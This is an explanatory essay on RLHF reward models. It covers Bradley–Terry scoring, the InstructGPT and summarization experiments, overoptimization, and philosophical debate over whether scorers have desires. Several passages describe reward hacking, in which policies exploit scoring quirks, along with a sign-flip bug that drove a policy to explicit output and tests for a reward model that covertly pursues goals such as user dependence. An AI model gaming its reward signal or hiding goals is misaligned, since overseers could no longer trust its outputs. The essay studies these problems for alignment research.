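# Reward models as predictors of human preference that pursue nothing

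## What a reward model is and what it would take to understand preferences

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to score text instead of writing it. Given a prompt and a finished response, it outputs one number, which is meant to be higher for responses that people prefer. AI companies use these scores to train chatbots and other text-writing systems toward answers people like, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

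Suppose a reward model scores two apologies for a missed birthday. One reads "I'm sorry you felt let down." The other reads "I forgot, which was careless, and I'd like to take you to dinner on Friday." Most people would choose the second, and a competent reward model would probably score it higher too. Doing that reliably takes some sensitivity to blame, evasion and repair, or at least to features of the wording that tend to accompany them. But the model gains nothing from either apology. Nobody wronged it, no friendship depends on the outcome, and scoring leaves its parameters unchanged. The model seems to grasp what people want while wanting nothing itself, but both claims need to be checked against how it works.

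### From language model to scorer

A reward model starts as a base model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The base model condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers, and its last layer turns that list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace the last layer with one that outputs a single number. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable settings of the network. They replaced a layer with 50,257 outputs, one per token, with a layer that computes a single weighted sum of the 1,280 numbers in GPT-2's list. The weights in the new layer started out random.

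Only that last layer is trained from scratch. The layers below it start with what the base model learned about apologies, tact and grammar, which may be why the new training takes little data. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a system to continue stories in a cheerful tone, 5,000 human comparisons worked about as well as 20,000. They suggest a link to earlier work in which pretrained models learned to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples. So much of what a reward model appears to have learned about people was probably in the base model already.

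The new material is preference data, records of which of two or more responses a person chose. Ziegler's labelers picked the best of four. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had people choose between two summaries of a Reddit post. Choices are easier to work with than numerical ratings. Ziegler and colleagues first tried a 1–10 scale, but found that two good labelers would often use it differently and that ratings drifted as the texts changed. Training then adjusts the network so that the chosen response scores higher relative to the rejected one. This is ordinary supervised learning, like teaching a network to label photographs, and the network takes no actions and collects no reward during it.

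### What a score means

Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. The loss, which training reduces, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual choice:

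loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the frank apology (A) scores 2.0 and the evasive one (B) scores 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is 0.82, so the model predicts that about 82 people in 100 would choose A. If the person chose A, the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If the person chose B, it is −log 0.18, or 1.70. Training changes the gap in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the rejected option, which is 0.18 if the person chose A and 0.82 if they chose B. A choice of B therefore narrows the gap about four and a half times as strongly as a choice of A widens it.

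Adding 10 to both scores makes them 12.0 and 10.5, but the gap is still 1.5, so neither the probability nor the loss changes. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. The data don't determine where zero is, so developers set it by convention. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, rescaled their rewards to average zero, while Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Because people compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt wouldn't change any predictions either. A recipe that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than an apology that scores 2 on a different prompt.

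Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Likewise, the gap between two responses' scores reflects how often people choose one over the other. If 70 people in 100 choose A over B, the best-fitting gap is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, whether the 70 felt strongly or hardly cared. Giving each response a single score also forces the ranking to be consistent. If A leads B by 1.5 and B leads C by 1.5, then A must lead C by 3.0, which predicts a 95% chance that a person chooses A over C. No set of scores can represent people who choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

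In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the same formula as a theory of choice called noisy rationality, in which a person picks each option with probability proportional to e raised to some multiple of its value. People therefore choose better options more often, but not always. They object that human errors such as framing effects and loss aversion are systematic, so random noise models them poorly. Christiano and colleagues made a small correction for error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which would change the 0.82 above to 0.79.

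### Training and filtering a policy

The policy is the language model that writes the responses. Once the reward model is ready, developers usually freeze it and use it to score them. The simplest use is best-of-n, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the developers keep the one with the highest score, without changing either network.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million responses to train the policy, but at most 60,000 human-labeled samples to train the reward model. People had therefore judged almost none of the responses that shaped the policy.

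Left alone, this process can wander a long way from sensible prose. In one experiment Ziegler's team used a classifier of positive product reviews in place of human judgment and put no limit on the policy, which ended up producing strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score:

total reward = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

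In this expression, x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting policy, and β is the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from π₀, in units called nats. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats for their cheerful stories. At that distance, a typical 24-token continuation was about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as under the original model, or about 1.5 times as likely per token. Stiennon and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy from settling on one kind of answer and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

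A bug in the 2019 project shows the different roles of the two networks. Someone reorganizing the code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. The same mistake flipped the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and with the reward reversed, the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The reward model's ranking of texts from bad to good worked just as well for finding the bad ones, and the training code determined which way the policy moved.

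### How the method reached chatbots

Reward models predate the systems that made them famous. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained one on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long, then used it to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. About an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They called the learned function a "preference-predictor", which is still a fair description. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models, and Stiennon and colleagues scaled it up with nearly 65,000 comparisons of summaries. People preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. OpenAI's InstructGPT extended the method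 to general instructions in 2022. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), who trace this history in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, prefer the name "reward model" to anything grander because the networks serve as a target for optimization and need not accurately represent human values.

By 2026, reward models are one of several sources of reward. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers reward correctness directly. Many tasks can't be checked this way. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a mathematical proof, which can be written correctly in too many ways to check by simple matching. For open-ended work, developers also use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model checks one by one before the results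 are combined into a single reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats human feedback, checkable rewards and rubrics as three branches of one practice, and notes that rubrics apply more widely but depend heavily on the judge.

Developers mix these signals differently. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, describes a combination of rules, models that score a finished response, and generative reward models, which first write out a judgment in words. DeepSeek's engineers dropped single-number reward models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). They use rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to check, and the policy itself judges the rest by following rubrics. Predicting which of two texts people would choose is still part of the job, even where the output is no longer a single number. The judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), for example, compares a response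 with a fixed reference, and its developers trained it on preference pairs with a loss much like the one above.

### Four tests of understanding, and a definition of appetite

The field has no agreed standard for when a network understands preferences. The four tests below are this text's own, a working yardstick for the cases that follow. A reward model does well to the extent that:

- it predicts choices it has not seen;
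- its score follows people's reasons and not spurious cues, meaning features such as length that went with preferred responses in the data but are not why people preferred them;
- it holds in unfamiliar cases;
- it survives a search for high scores.

A reward model can't predict preferences perfectly, because people disagree. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prints two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. This question has no right answer, unlike a question about who is president. In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was nearly as accurate as a single human on choices outside its training data, which is near the practical limit. An accuracy of 70% can therefore be excellent or mediocre depending on how much people disagree,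 and is hard to interpret without a human figure for comparison.

A reward model can also predict preferences accurately by relying on the wrong features of a text, so it helps to change one feature and see how the score changes. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small improvements to summaries. The large reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the participants' roles, so that the summary attributed an action to the wrong person, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. Length and vocabulary probably don't explain that result, since the swap barely changes either. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The model had evidently learned something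 about who did what to whom, but also a bias toward long summaries.

The labelers' own reasons are a further difficulty. In the 2019 experiments, people preferred the trained policy's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, even though the policy mostly copied whole sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking for copying to confirm accuracy quickly. If so, a reward model that scored copied sentences highly was predicting its labelers accurately but failing to measure what the researchers meant by a good summary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a deeper version of this objection, arguing that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, and that a record of choices loses that structure. Two people may both pick the frank apology, one for the admission of fault and the other for the dinner, and the data will contain two identical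 entries. This is a strong objection to the idea that the score is a person's values, but it applies less to the network that computes the score, since the layers beneath the single output may well represent admissions and dinners separately. Testing the model on edited texts can help to show whether they do.

New cases can differ slightly or greatly from a reward model's training data. The Reddit-trained reward model agreed with people on summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the people agreed among themselves (66.9%). This is a strong result, but the change was small, from one kind of English summary to another. More generally, *C2* (2026) lists poor performance outside the training domain and sensitivity to superficial features as known weaknesses of single-number reward models.

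Survival under search is a separate requirement because rare mistakes barely affect average accuracy. If one response in a thousand has a quirk that earns it an absurdly high score, the quirk will appear in about one pair in 500 and lower accuracy on an ordinary test by at most 0.2 percentage points. But if you draw a thousand responses to a single prompt and keep the top scorer, there is a 63% chance that you will select a response with the quirk. Reinforcement learning can find such quirks even more efficiently. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies against an early version of their reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until higher scores went with summaries that people liked less. This is called overoptimization, and it can be severe even with a reward model that did well on the other three tests.

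All four tests concern how well scores match human judgment, and none of them helps show whether a system wants anything. A system wants something, or has an "appetite" as the term is used here, if it chooses its actions because of the outcomes they produce.

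## InstructGPT's reward model, and whether it wants anything

InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, extended the use of reward models from summaries and stories to everyday requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a 6-billion-parameter network to score responses, then used its scores to train policies of three sizes. The network writes out no reasoning, keeps no memory of earlier texts and does nothing with the score it outputs. This simplicity makes it a good case for asking whether anything in a reward model counts as wanting.

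### Rankings from forty contractors

The team hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Part of the screening test measured how often a candidate agreed with the researchers' judgments. The contractors then worked through about 33,000 prompts. Customers had typed many of these into OpenAI's test page, and the contractors had written others. Typical prompts were requests for ways to regain enthusiasm for a career, or for a story about a bear who makes friends with a seal.

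For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairs to compare, and a ranking of nine gives 36. But when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the network overfitted, meaning it learned the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Pairs from the same ranking share responses, so when a ranking had nine responses, the network trained on each response eight times in a single pass through the data. Ouyang and colleagues therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged the Bradley–Terry loss over them.

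Suppose four responses score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. If the contractor ranked them in that order, the average loss over the six pairs is 0.26. If the contractor instead ranked the second response above the first, that one reversed pair raises the average to 0.43, and training pushes the top two scores closer together. Averaging gives every prompt the same weight, however many responses the contractor ranked.

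The researchers also tried a reward model with 175 billion parameters. It could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and it needed far more computing power, so they used the 6-billion-parameter model for every policy.

### What 72% accuracy means

A reward model might learn preferences that people share, or only the habits of the particular people who supplied its data. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained each model on data from four of them. These models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of choices by the group left out. The small drop suggests that most of what the models learned was shared across the contractors. The figures are for these test models, not the final reward model, which was trained on data from all the contractors.

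The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate set of people, who had taken no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed with one another on 77.3%. The lower figure is the fair comparison for the model's accuracy, because the five groups all came from the original contractors. By that standard, the model predicts a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor's choice does.

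This doesn't show that the model predicts as well as any predictor could. Suppose that on every comparison 84% of contractors would choose one response and 16% the other. Two contractors picked at random would then agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), but a predictor that always named the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time. Now suppose that the contractors are unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. They would still agree about 73% of the time, but no predictor could be right more often than that without knowing who was choosing. Both cases fit the published agreement rate, so the highest achievable accuracy could be anywhere from 73% to 84%. The model may already be close to that limit, or a better predictor may be able to do considerably better.

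Two equally accurate judges can make different mistakes. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. The pumpkin would very probably explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedges partly because they told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. Contractors may have favored answers that hedge, and the reward model may have picked this up. If so, it learned to associate hedging with good answers without learning when hedging is silly, a failure that is easy to miss from a 72% accuracy figure alone.

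While producing the training data, contractors were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers reversed the order because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. Even a perfect predictor of the training rankings would therefore have favored some answers that would have scored lower under the final standard. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures the preferences of a particular group of paid workers following OpenAI's instructions, and they don't claim that it captures human values in general.

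### The case that it wants nothing

Several facts about InstructGPT's reward model count against its having an appetite.

Its loss compares scores with rankings that contractors had already made. No score could change a ranking, so training never favored a score for its effects. Compare a sales manager who earns a bonus whenever her forecast comes true. She can earn it by forecasting well, or by pushing sales toward whatever she forecast. The reward model had no way to do the equivalent of pushing sales. (Some later reward models write out their reasoning, and developers train those by reinforcement learning, so this argument doesn't carry over to them directly.)

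The reward model also takes no action. It computes a score from a prompt and one response in a single pass through its layers. Its input doesn't include the rival response, so it doesn't choose between the two. The loss function compares the two scores during training, and some other program compares them afterwards.

Finally, a high score does not benefit the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues kept the model fixed while an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) trained each policy on 256,000 scored responses, so a score of 3 had no more effect on the reward model than a score of −3.

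A copy of the reward model does change during reinforcement learning, though. PPO also uses a value function, a network that estimates the score a response is likely to get, to measure whether the response did better or worse than expected. Ouyang and colleagues initialized the value function from the reward model and kept training it alongside the policy. That training favors only more accurate estimates of the rewards that responses receive, so the value function is still a predictor.

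### Reversing the search

Another test is to change the program that uses the scores and leave the reward model alone. Given a prompt and a hundred responses, one program can keep the response with the highest score, which is the one contractors are predicted to like best, and another can keep the one with the lowest. The reward model computes the same hundred scores for both programs. The sign error in the 2019 experiments by Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the use of the scores in this way.

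Chess programs have long worked this way by design. A single evaluation function gives each position a score, for example a positive one when White is better. The program looks for moves that lead to high scores on White's turn and low scores on Black's. The same function guides the choice of moves for both sides, so it would be odd to say that it wants either side to win.

In each use of InstructGPT's reward model, the goal came from the people and programs using its scores. The researchers used the scores to train policies and to choose which version of a model to keep. They also used them to judge a contest in which two of them each spent an hour looking for opening text that would make the original GPT-3 follow instructions better. The winning text was the one that led GPT-3 to the highest reward-model score.

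The sign of the scores isn't arbitrary, however. If you multiplied a trained reward model's scores by −1, its loss would increase sharply, because it would now predict that contractors choose the responses they had rejected. Training determines which end of the scale means "preferred", but not which end anybody should aim for.

One objection is that the same trick would work on a person. If a surgeon rewired a woman's nerves so that her hands pushed away whatever she found most appealing, nobody would conclude that she had never wanted anything. But her wants would still show in other ways, such as distress, complaints and attempts to have the operation undone. Nothing comparable happens in a reward model when a program keeps the lowest-scoring response. The test shows that the scores alone don't determine what, if anything, a system pursues, though they could still be one half of a system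 that does pursue something.

### Two lists for one basket

Philosophers' standard way of distinguishing a prediction from an aim goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man fills his basket from a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. At the end, the two lists may be word for word the same. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that if the list and the basket don't match, the detective changes his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit". Beliefs are meant to fit the world, as the detective's list is meant to fit the basket, while the world is meant to fit desires, as the basket is meant to fit the shopper's list.

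During its own training, the reward model's output is like a detective's list, a record that is corrected when it doesn't match the facts. When the model's scores disagree with a contractor's ranking, the training program changes the scores and leaves the ranking as it is.

The direction of fit changes once the researchers start to train a policy. When the policy writes a response that scores badly, PPO changes the policy until it writes something else, and leaves the reward model as it was. The scores now function much like a shopping list, as if the detective had handed his notes to a second shopper, who bought everything on them. The notes are the same as before, so direction of fit depends on how a system uses a list rather than on what the list contains.

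This partly helps the case against appetite, since the reward model does only the detective's work, but it leaves room for an objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) notes that philosophers disagree about what the direction-of-fit metaphor literally means. Some take it to be about whether the state of mind or the world ought to change when the two don't match. Others read it causally, so that desires are states that tend to bring about what would satisfy them. On the causal reading, a reward model in use during training looks rather more like a desire than a belief, because its scores make high-scoring text more common.

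### A scorer joined to a search

Whether that resemblance is enough depends on what a desire is. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, lists three main answers among philosophers who want their theories to fit with science. The essential feature of a desire could be pleasure, a kind of learning, or the fact that it leads to action. The pleasure account raises the question of whether the network is conscious, which neither its accuracy nor its training procedure can settle. The action and learning accounts both raise problems for the argument so far.

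According to the action-based account of desire, the most widely held, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. Suppose a policy writes 16 apologies, a reward model scores them, and a short program keeps the one with the highest score. If you delete that apology, the program keeps the runner-up, and if you add a better one, it switches to that. Together, the reward model and the program behave as though they were trying to get a good apology.

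In this simple form, however, the account also credits people with desires they don't have. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who tends to stutter. She is disposed to act so as to stutter but has no desire to. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) recounts the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. Few people would say that he wants the radios on, and it is at least as hard to say that the program that keeps the highest-scoring apology wants anything.

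The philosopher Michael Smith defends a more careful version, on which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Someone who wants a mango will go to the fridge, the shop or a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. The apology program has no such beliefs. It chooses a text by its score, which reflects how contractors would compare that text with others. It doesn't estimate what will happen after someone sends the apology, and it would choose the same one if nobody were going to send it.

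Other combinations come closer to having an appetite. Suppose a scorer estimated how likely a friend was to forgive you, and a program searched through possible actions (writing, phoning, turning up with flowers) for the one with the best estimate. If the friend changed her number, the program would give up on phoning and try something else. Under the working definition, that system would have an appetite or something very near one. Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, argues that intelligence doesn't require goals, since an algorithm can select actions without searching for the ones that do best by some fixed measure. But this combination is the exception, according to the discussion beneath his essay. A system that only proves or disproves statements pursues nothing, but if you ask it which action would maximize some function and then carry out the answer, the resulting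 behavior is directed at a goal. Shah expects economic pressure to push developers toward goal-directed systems by default.

Even in that combination, the scorer only estimates how likely forgiveness is. If the program were instructed to look for the lowest estimate, the same scorer would help it prolong the quarrel. The scorer plays the role of a belief, and the program pursues forgiveness because it is instructed to maximize the estimate.

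The philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed a variant of the action-based account that is harder to answer. On their version, a desire is a state whose function is to produce certain actions, whether or not it succeeds. OpenAI built its reward model to steer policies, so steering is arguably its function. One can reply that the model serves this function by accurately predicting what contractors prefer, much as a map serves a traveler by accurately showing roads. A defender of the variant could still insist that the reward model and PPO form one mechanism whose function is to produce text that contractors like. That seems fair, but it makes the whole training setup, rather than the reward model, the candidate for having a desire.

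### Desire as whatever drives learning

The learning-based account is a greater threat because it doesn't require action. Timothy Schroeder proposed it in 2004, and he and Nomy Arpaly developed it in 2014. According to their reward theory of desire, to want something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. The brain's reward system continually compares the reward it receives with the reward it predicted. It strengthens whatever led to a better outcome than predicted and weakens whatever led to a worse one.

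Pober retells the authors' example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. Juan steps back as his partner approaches, she smiles, and his brain releases a signal that makes the same step more likely next time. On the reward theory, for Juan to want her smile, or the approval it expresses, is for his brain to treat the smile as a reward. He has this want even while asleep, because it consists in how his reward system is organized, just as a light bulb stays wired to its switch when the light is off.

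The theory's description of desire fits a reward model uncomfortably well. A reward model takes in a representation of a response and outputs a number, and that number drives learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that, under this theory, a creature that by its nature can neither move nor feel could still have a desire, so the usual defense, that the reward model never does anything, fails here. If the theory is right, the reward model seems to be where the combined system's desires are located.

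The part of a system that produces a desire is not the same as the thing that has it. When Juan wants his partner to smile, the desire belongs to Juan, not to the cells that release the reward signal. In InstructGPT, the reward model supplies the signal and the policy learns from it, so the best candidate for the owner of any desire is the whole arrangement of reward model, PPO and policy. That arrangement exists only during training. Once the finished policy is deployed, no scores drive any learning in it, and this particular source of desire is gone. This is an odd result for anyone who thinks that if RLHF creates wants, the finished chatbot should have them.

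In his revision of the theory, Pober argues that desires belong to the part of the reward system that predicts reward, not the part that registers it on arrival. His example is Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and is sure she will hate them, but tries some to be polite and loves them. Under the original theory, her desire depends on how her reward system responds when she eats, but under the revised one it depends on what the system predicted beforehand. In InstructGPT, the network that predicts rewards is the value function, a copy of the reward model that keeps learning during training. If Pober is right, desires don't belong to the frozen reward model even in the combined system. The value function doesn't fit his account easily either, because he ties predicted reward to the motivation to go and get things, whereas PPO uses the value function only to grade responses that the policy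 has already written.

The theory itself is also open to doubt. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder's argument depends on a link between reward and desire. In ordinary speech, a reward consists in being given something one desires, so if the theory of reinforcement learning reveals what rewards are, it also reveals what desires are. This works only if "reward" means the same thing in ordinary speech and in the theory. Pober concedes that the technical sense is related to the ordinary one but not reducible to it, since a technical reward needs no effort, for example. Machine learning engineers use the word even more loosely, for any number they feed into a training algorithm, so their calling the output of InstructGPT's scorer a reward is no evidence that anyone is receiving something they want.

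### Whether the policy wants the score

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we shouldn't expect training with a reward model to produce something that wants high scores. His argument covers the family of algorithms that includes PPO, in which reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing trash and bins at those moments, so the reward strengthens that processing. Computations about the button haven't been driving the robot's actions, so there are none for the reward to strengthen. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which makes it less tempting to imagine that the robot wants it.

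Turner rejects the common argument that training must produce policies that aim at high reward because it selects for policies that get high reward. He says the same reasoning would imply that animals aim to pass on their genes, since evolution selected for animals that do, but animals generally don't aim at that. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. He doesn't rule out that a trained system might come to value reward, and thinks some people do, but he expects it to be a weaker, secondary motive.

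The opposite view also has some merit. One can judge a trained system by what its behavior leads to and set aside what it "really" cares about. A capable policy trained hard against a reward model will produce what the reward model scores highly, so the reward model in effect defines what the policy wants. On this view, researchers who worry about an AI's values should study the reward model directly. They can feed it any text they like, and because it is an ordinary network trained by supervised learning, it should generalize much as other such networks do.

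InstructGPT's hedging is consistent with both views. If the reward model did favor hedging, as suspected, a quirk in the scores became a habit of the policy, and anyone who had studied the scores closely could have predicted it. But the policy may not hedge in order to score well. It may simply have learned to hedge, as Turner's account would suggest. The two explanations predict different behavior only when a policy can choose between a high score and the kind of answer that usually earns one. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" by that choice, as a system that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Neither explanation requires the reward model itself to want anything. Even if it defines what the policy wants, it can do so without wants of its own, much as a written specification determines what a builder builds.

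### Knowing what is good without caring

According to a much older objection, you can't understand that something is good without wanting it. Socrates seems to have held that to want something is to think it good. Many people still find it natural to say that if you really judge that you ought to go to a meeting, you must be at least slightly moved to go. If that is right, a reward model that grasped why the frank apology was better would have to be drawn to it, so a model that isn't drawn to anything hasn't grasped the value, however well it predicts.

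The usual counterexample is the amoralist, a person who knows what morality requires and doesn't care. He can explain why breaking a promise would be wrong and predict who will be hurt, then break it without guilt. If such a person is possible, and fiction and ordinary life both seem to supply examples, then one can understand a value without being moved by it. Severe depression suggests the same thing, since people who have it can see clearly that it would be good to get up and call a friend, yet feel no pull to do either.

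Defenders of the Socratic view reply that the amoralist judges only that breaking the promise is what other people call "wrong", not that it is wrong. The philosopher R. M. Hare called this an inverted-commas use of moral words. It is disputed whether the reply succeeds, but Hare's description fits a reward model almost perfectly. InstructGPT's reward model learned to predict which response contractors would call better, and nothing in its training required it to find anything better itself.

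So the objection doesn't show that the reward model must want something, whether or not an amoralist is possible. If he is possible, understanding a value doesn't require caring about it. If he isn't, the reward model is like an anthropologist who can predict which gift will insult a host without sharing the host's sense of honor. In that case, though, the reward model understands people's preferences but not the values behind them, and "it grasps what people want" is true only as a statement about people.

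David Lewis gave a more technical reason for distinguishing belief from desire. He showed that a standard form of decision theory leads to contradictions if we assume that a rational person is motivated to bring something about exactly to the extent that she believes it to be good. The contradictions arise because rational people revise their beliefs and desires in different ways. Other philosophers have tried to rescue the assumption by restating it, so the result isn't decisive. But a reward model's scores change only to fit evidence about people's choices, which is how beliefs change.

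In his 2013 essay on AI safety, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, Rob Bensinger also distinguished knowing from caring. An AI clever enough to work out what its makers meant wouldn't act on that knowledge merely because it had it. Its makers would still have to build it so that the knowledge guided what it did. A reward model is a simple example, because it only predicts which responses people will prefer, and PPO uses those predictions to train a separate model to write such responses.

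Ten years later, Matthew Barnett reopened the question in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argued that systems like GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can, so programmers were close to having a usable function that reflected human values. He took earlier work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to mean that its researchers had expected this to be hard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, replied that MIRI had been talking about getting human values into an AI's preferences, not its predictions. Barnett had said explicitly that he wasn't accusing MIRI of doubting that an AI would understand people.

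InstructGPT's reward model supports part of each position. It shows that engineers can extract knowledge of preferences from a language model and turn it into a number that other programs can use, which is more than having that knowledge in a system that doesn't act on it. But its 72% accuracy doesn't show what goals a policy trained on that number will have. Barnett's point is strongest if the function stays reliable when a system is optimized hard for high scores, which ordinary accuracy figures don't measure.

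### Goals left over from pretraining

The arguments so far concern what training encouraged the reward model to do, or what its surroundings let it do, but not what is inside the network. OpenAI built the reward model from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had already been trained on a large amount of text and on a set of question-answering and reasoning tasks. Perhaps that network already had goals of its own, and they survived when the researchers replaced its last layer.

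The loss can't rule out that the reward model pursues something, because a network that did so but gave the right scores on the training data would have the same loss as one that pursued nothing. Turner, whose argument rests on what reinforcement strengthens, says he hasn't tried to analyze how starting from a pretrained language model would affect it. Still, a goal that never affected the scores would be idle, and one that affected them on familiar prompts would usually make the predictions worse, so training would tend to remove it. A goal would be most likely to survive if it affected scores only on unfamiliar inputs, where training on the rankings hadn't constrained them.

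Finding traces of a goal inside the network wouldn't settle whether the reward model wants anything, because a model of text has to represent other people's goals. To score the evasive apology, the network may well need to represent the writer's aim of avoiding blame, but it would contain that aim only in the sense that a critic's mind contains Iago's goals. Reward models can also inherit measurable biases from their base models, but a fixed leaning toward certain words is no more a pursuit of a goal than the woman's stutter is.

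Better evidence would be scores that change depending on what they will cause. Researchers could add a line to the prompt saying that a program will send the user the lowest-scoring response. The contractors' opinions of the responses would stay the same, so a predictor should keep its ranking, allowing for some effect from the strange wording. A network that set its scores to get good answers sent would reverse the ranking. An unchanged ranking would be weak evidence against such a goal in a 2022 model, which might not understand the added line, but stronger evidence in a more capable model.

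Testing for a more specific goal would require a different check. Suppose a reward model seemed to favor answers that kept people dependent on chatbots. Researchers could train a second reward model on the same rankings, starting from a different base model, to see whether the tendency came from the contractors or from pretraining. They could then write some prompts where a flattering answer would bring the user back and others where only a blunt one would. If the reward model had only learned to favor flattery, it would do so in both cases. If it scored the blunt answer higher only where bluntness would bring the user back, and contractors did not, it would be much harder to dismiss the idea that the model wanted users to be dependent.

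## Reward models trained to copy another reward model: how optimization breaks the prediction

InstructGPT's reward model predicted contractors' choices about as well as other contractors could, but this accuracy was measured on responses that nobody had selected for their scores. In practice, developers optimize a policy to produce responses that score highly, and Stiennon and colleagues had already found that summaries improved and then got worse as this optimization increased. Measuring the decline properly would require people to judge new responses at every stage of optimization, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided that cost by replacing the people with another reward model.

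### A stand-in for the labelers

The stand-in was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores were the gold reward, the standard for everything else in the experiment. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and set aside 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Their scores were the proxy reward. The researchers then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, and tracked both rewards.

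Contractors can disagree with one another, but the gold model always gives the same response the same score, so any disagreement between the proxy and the gold model is the proxy's error.

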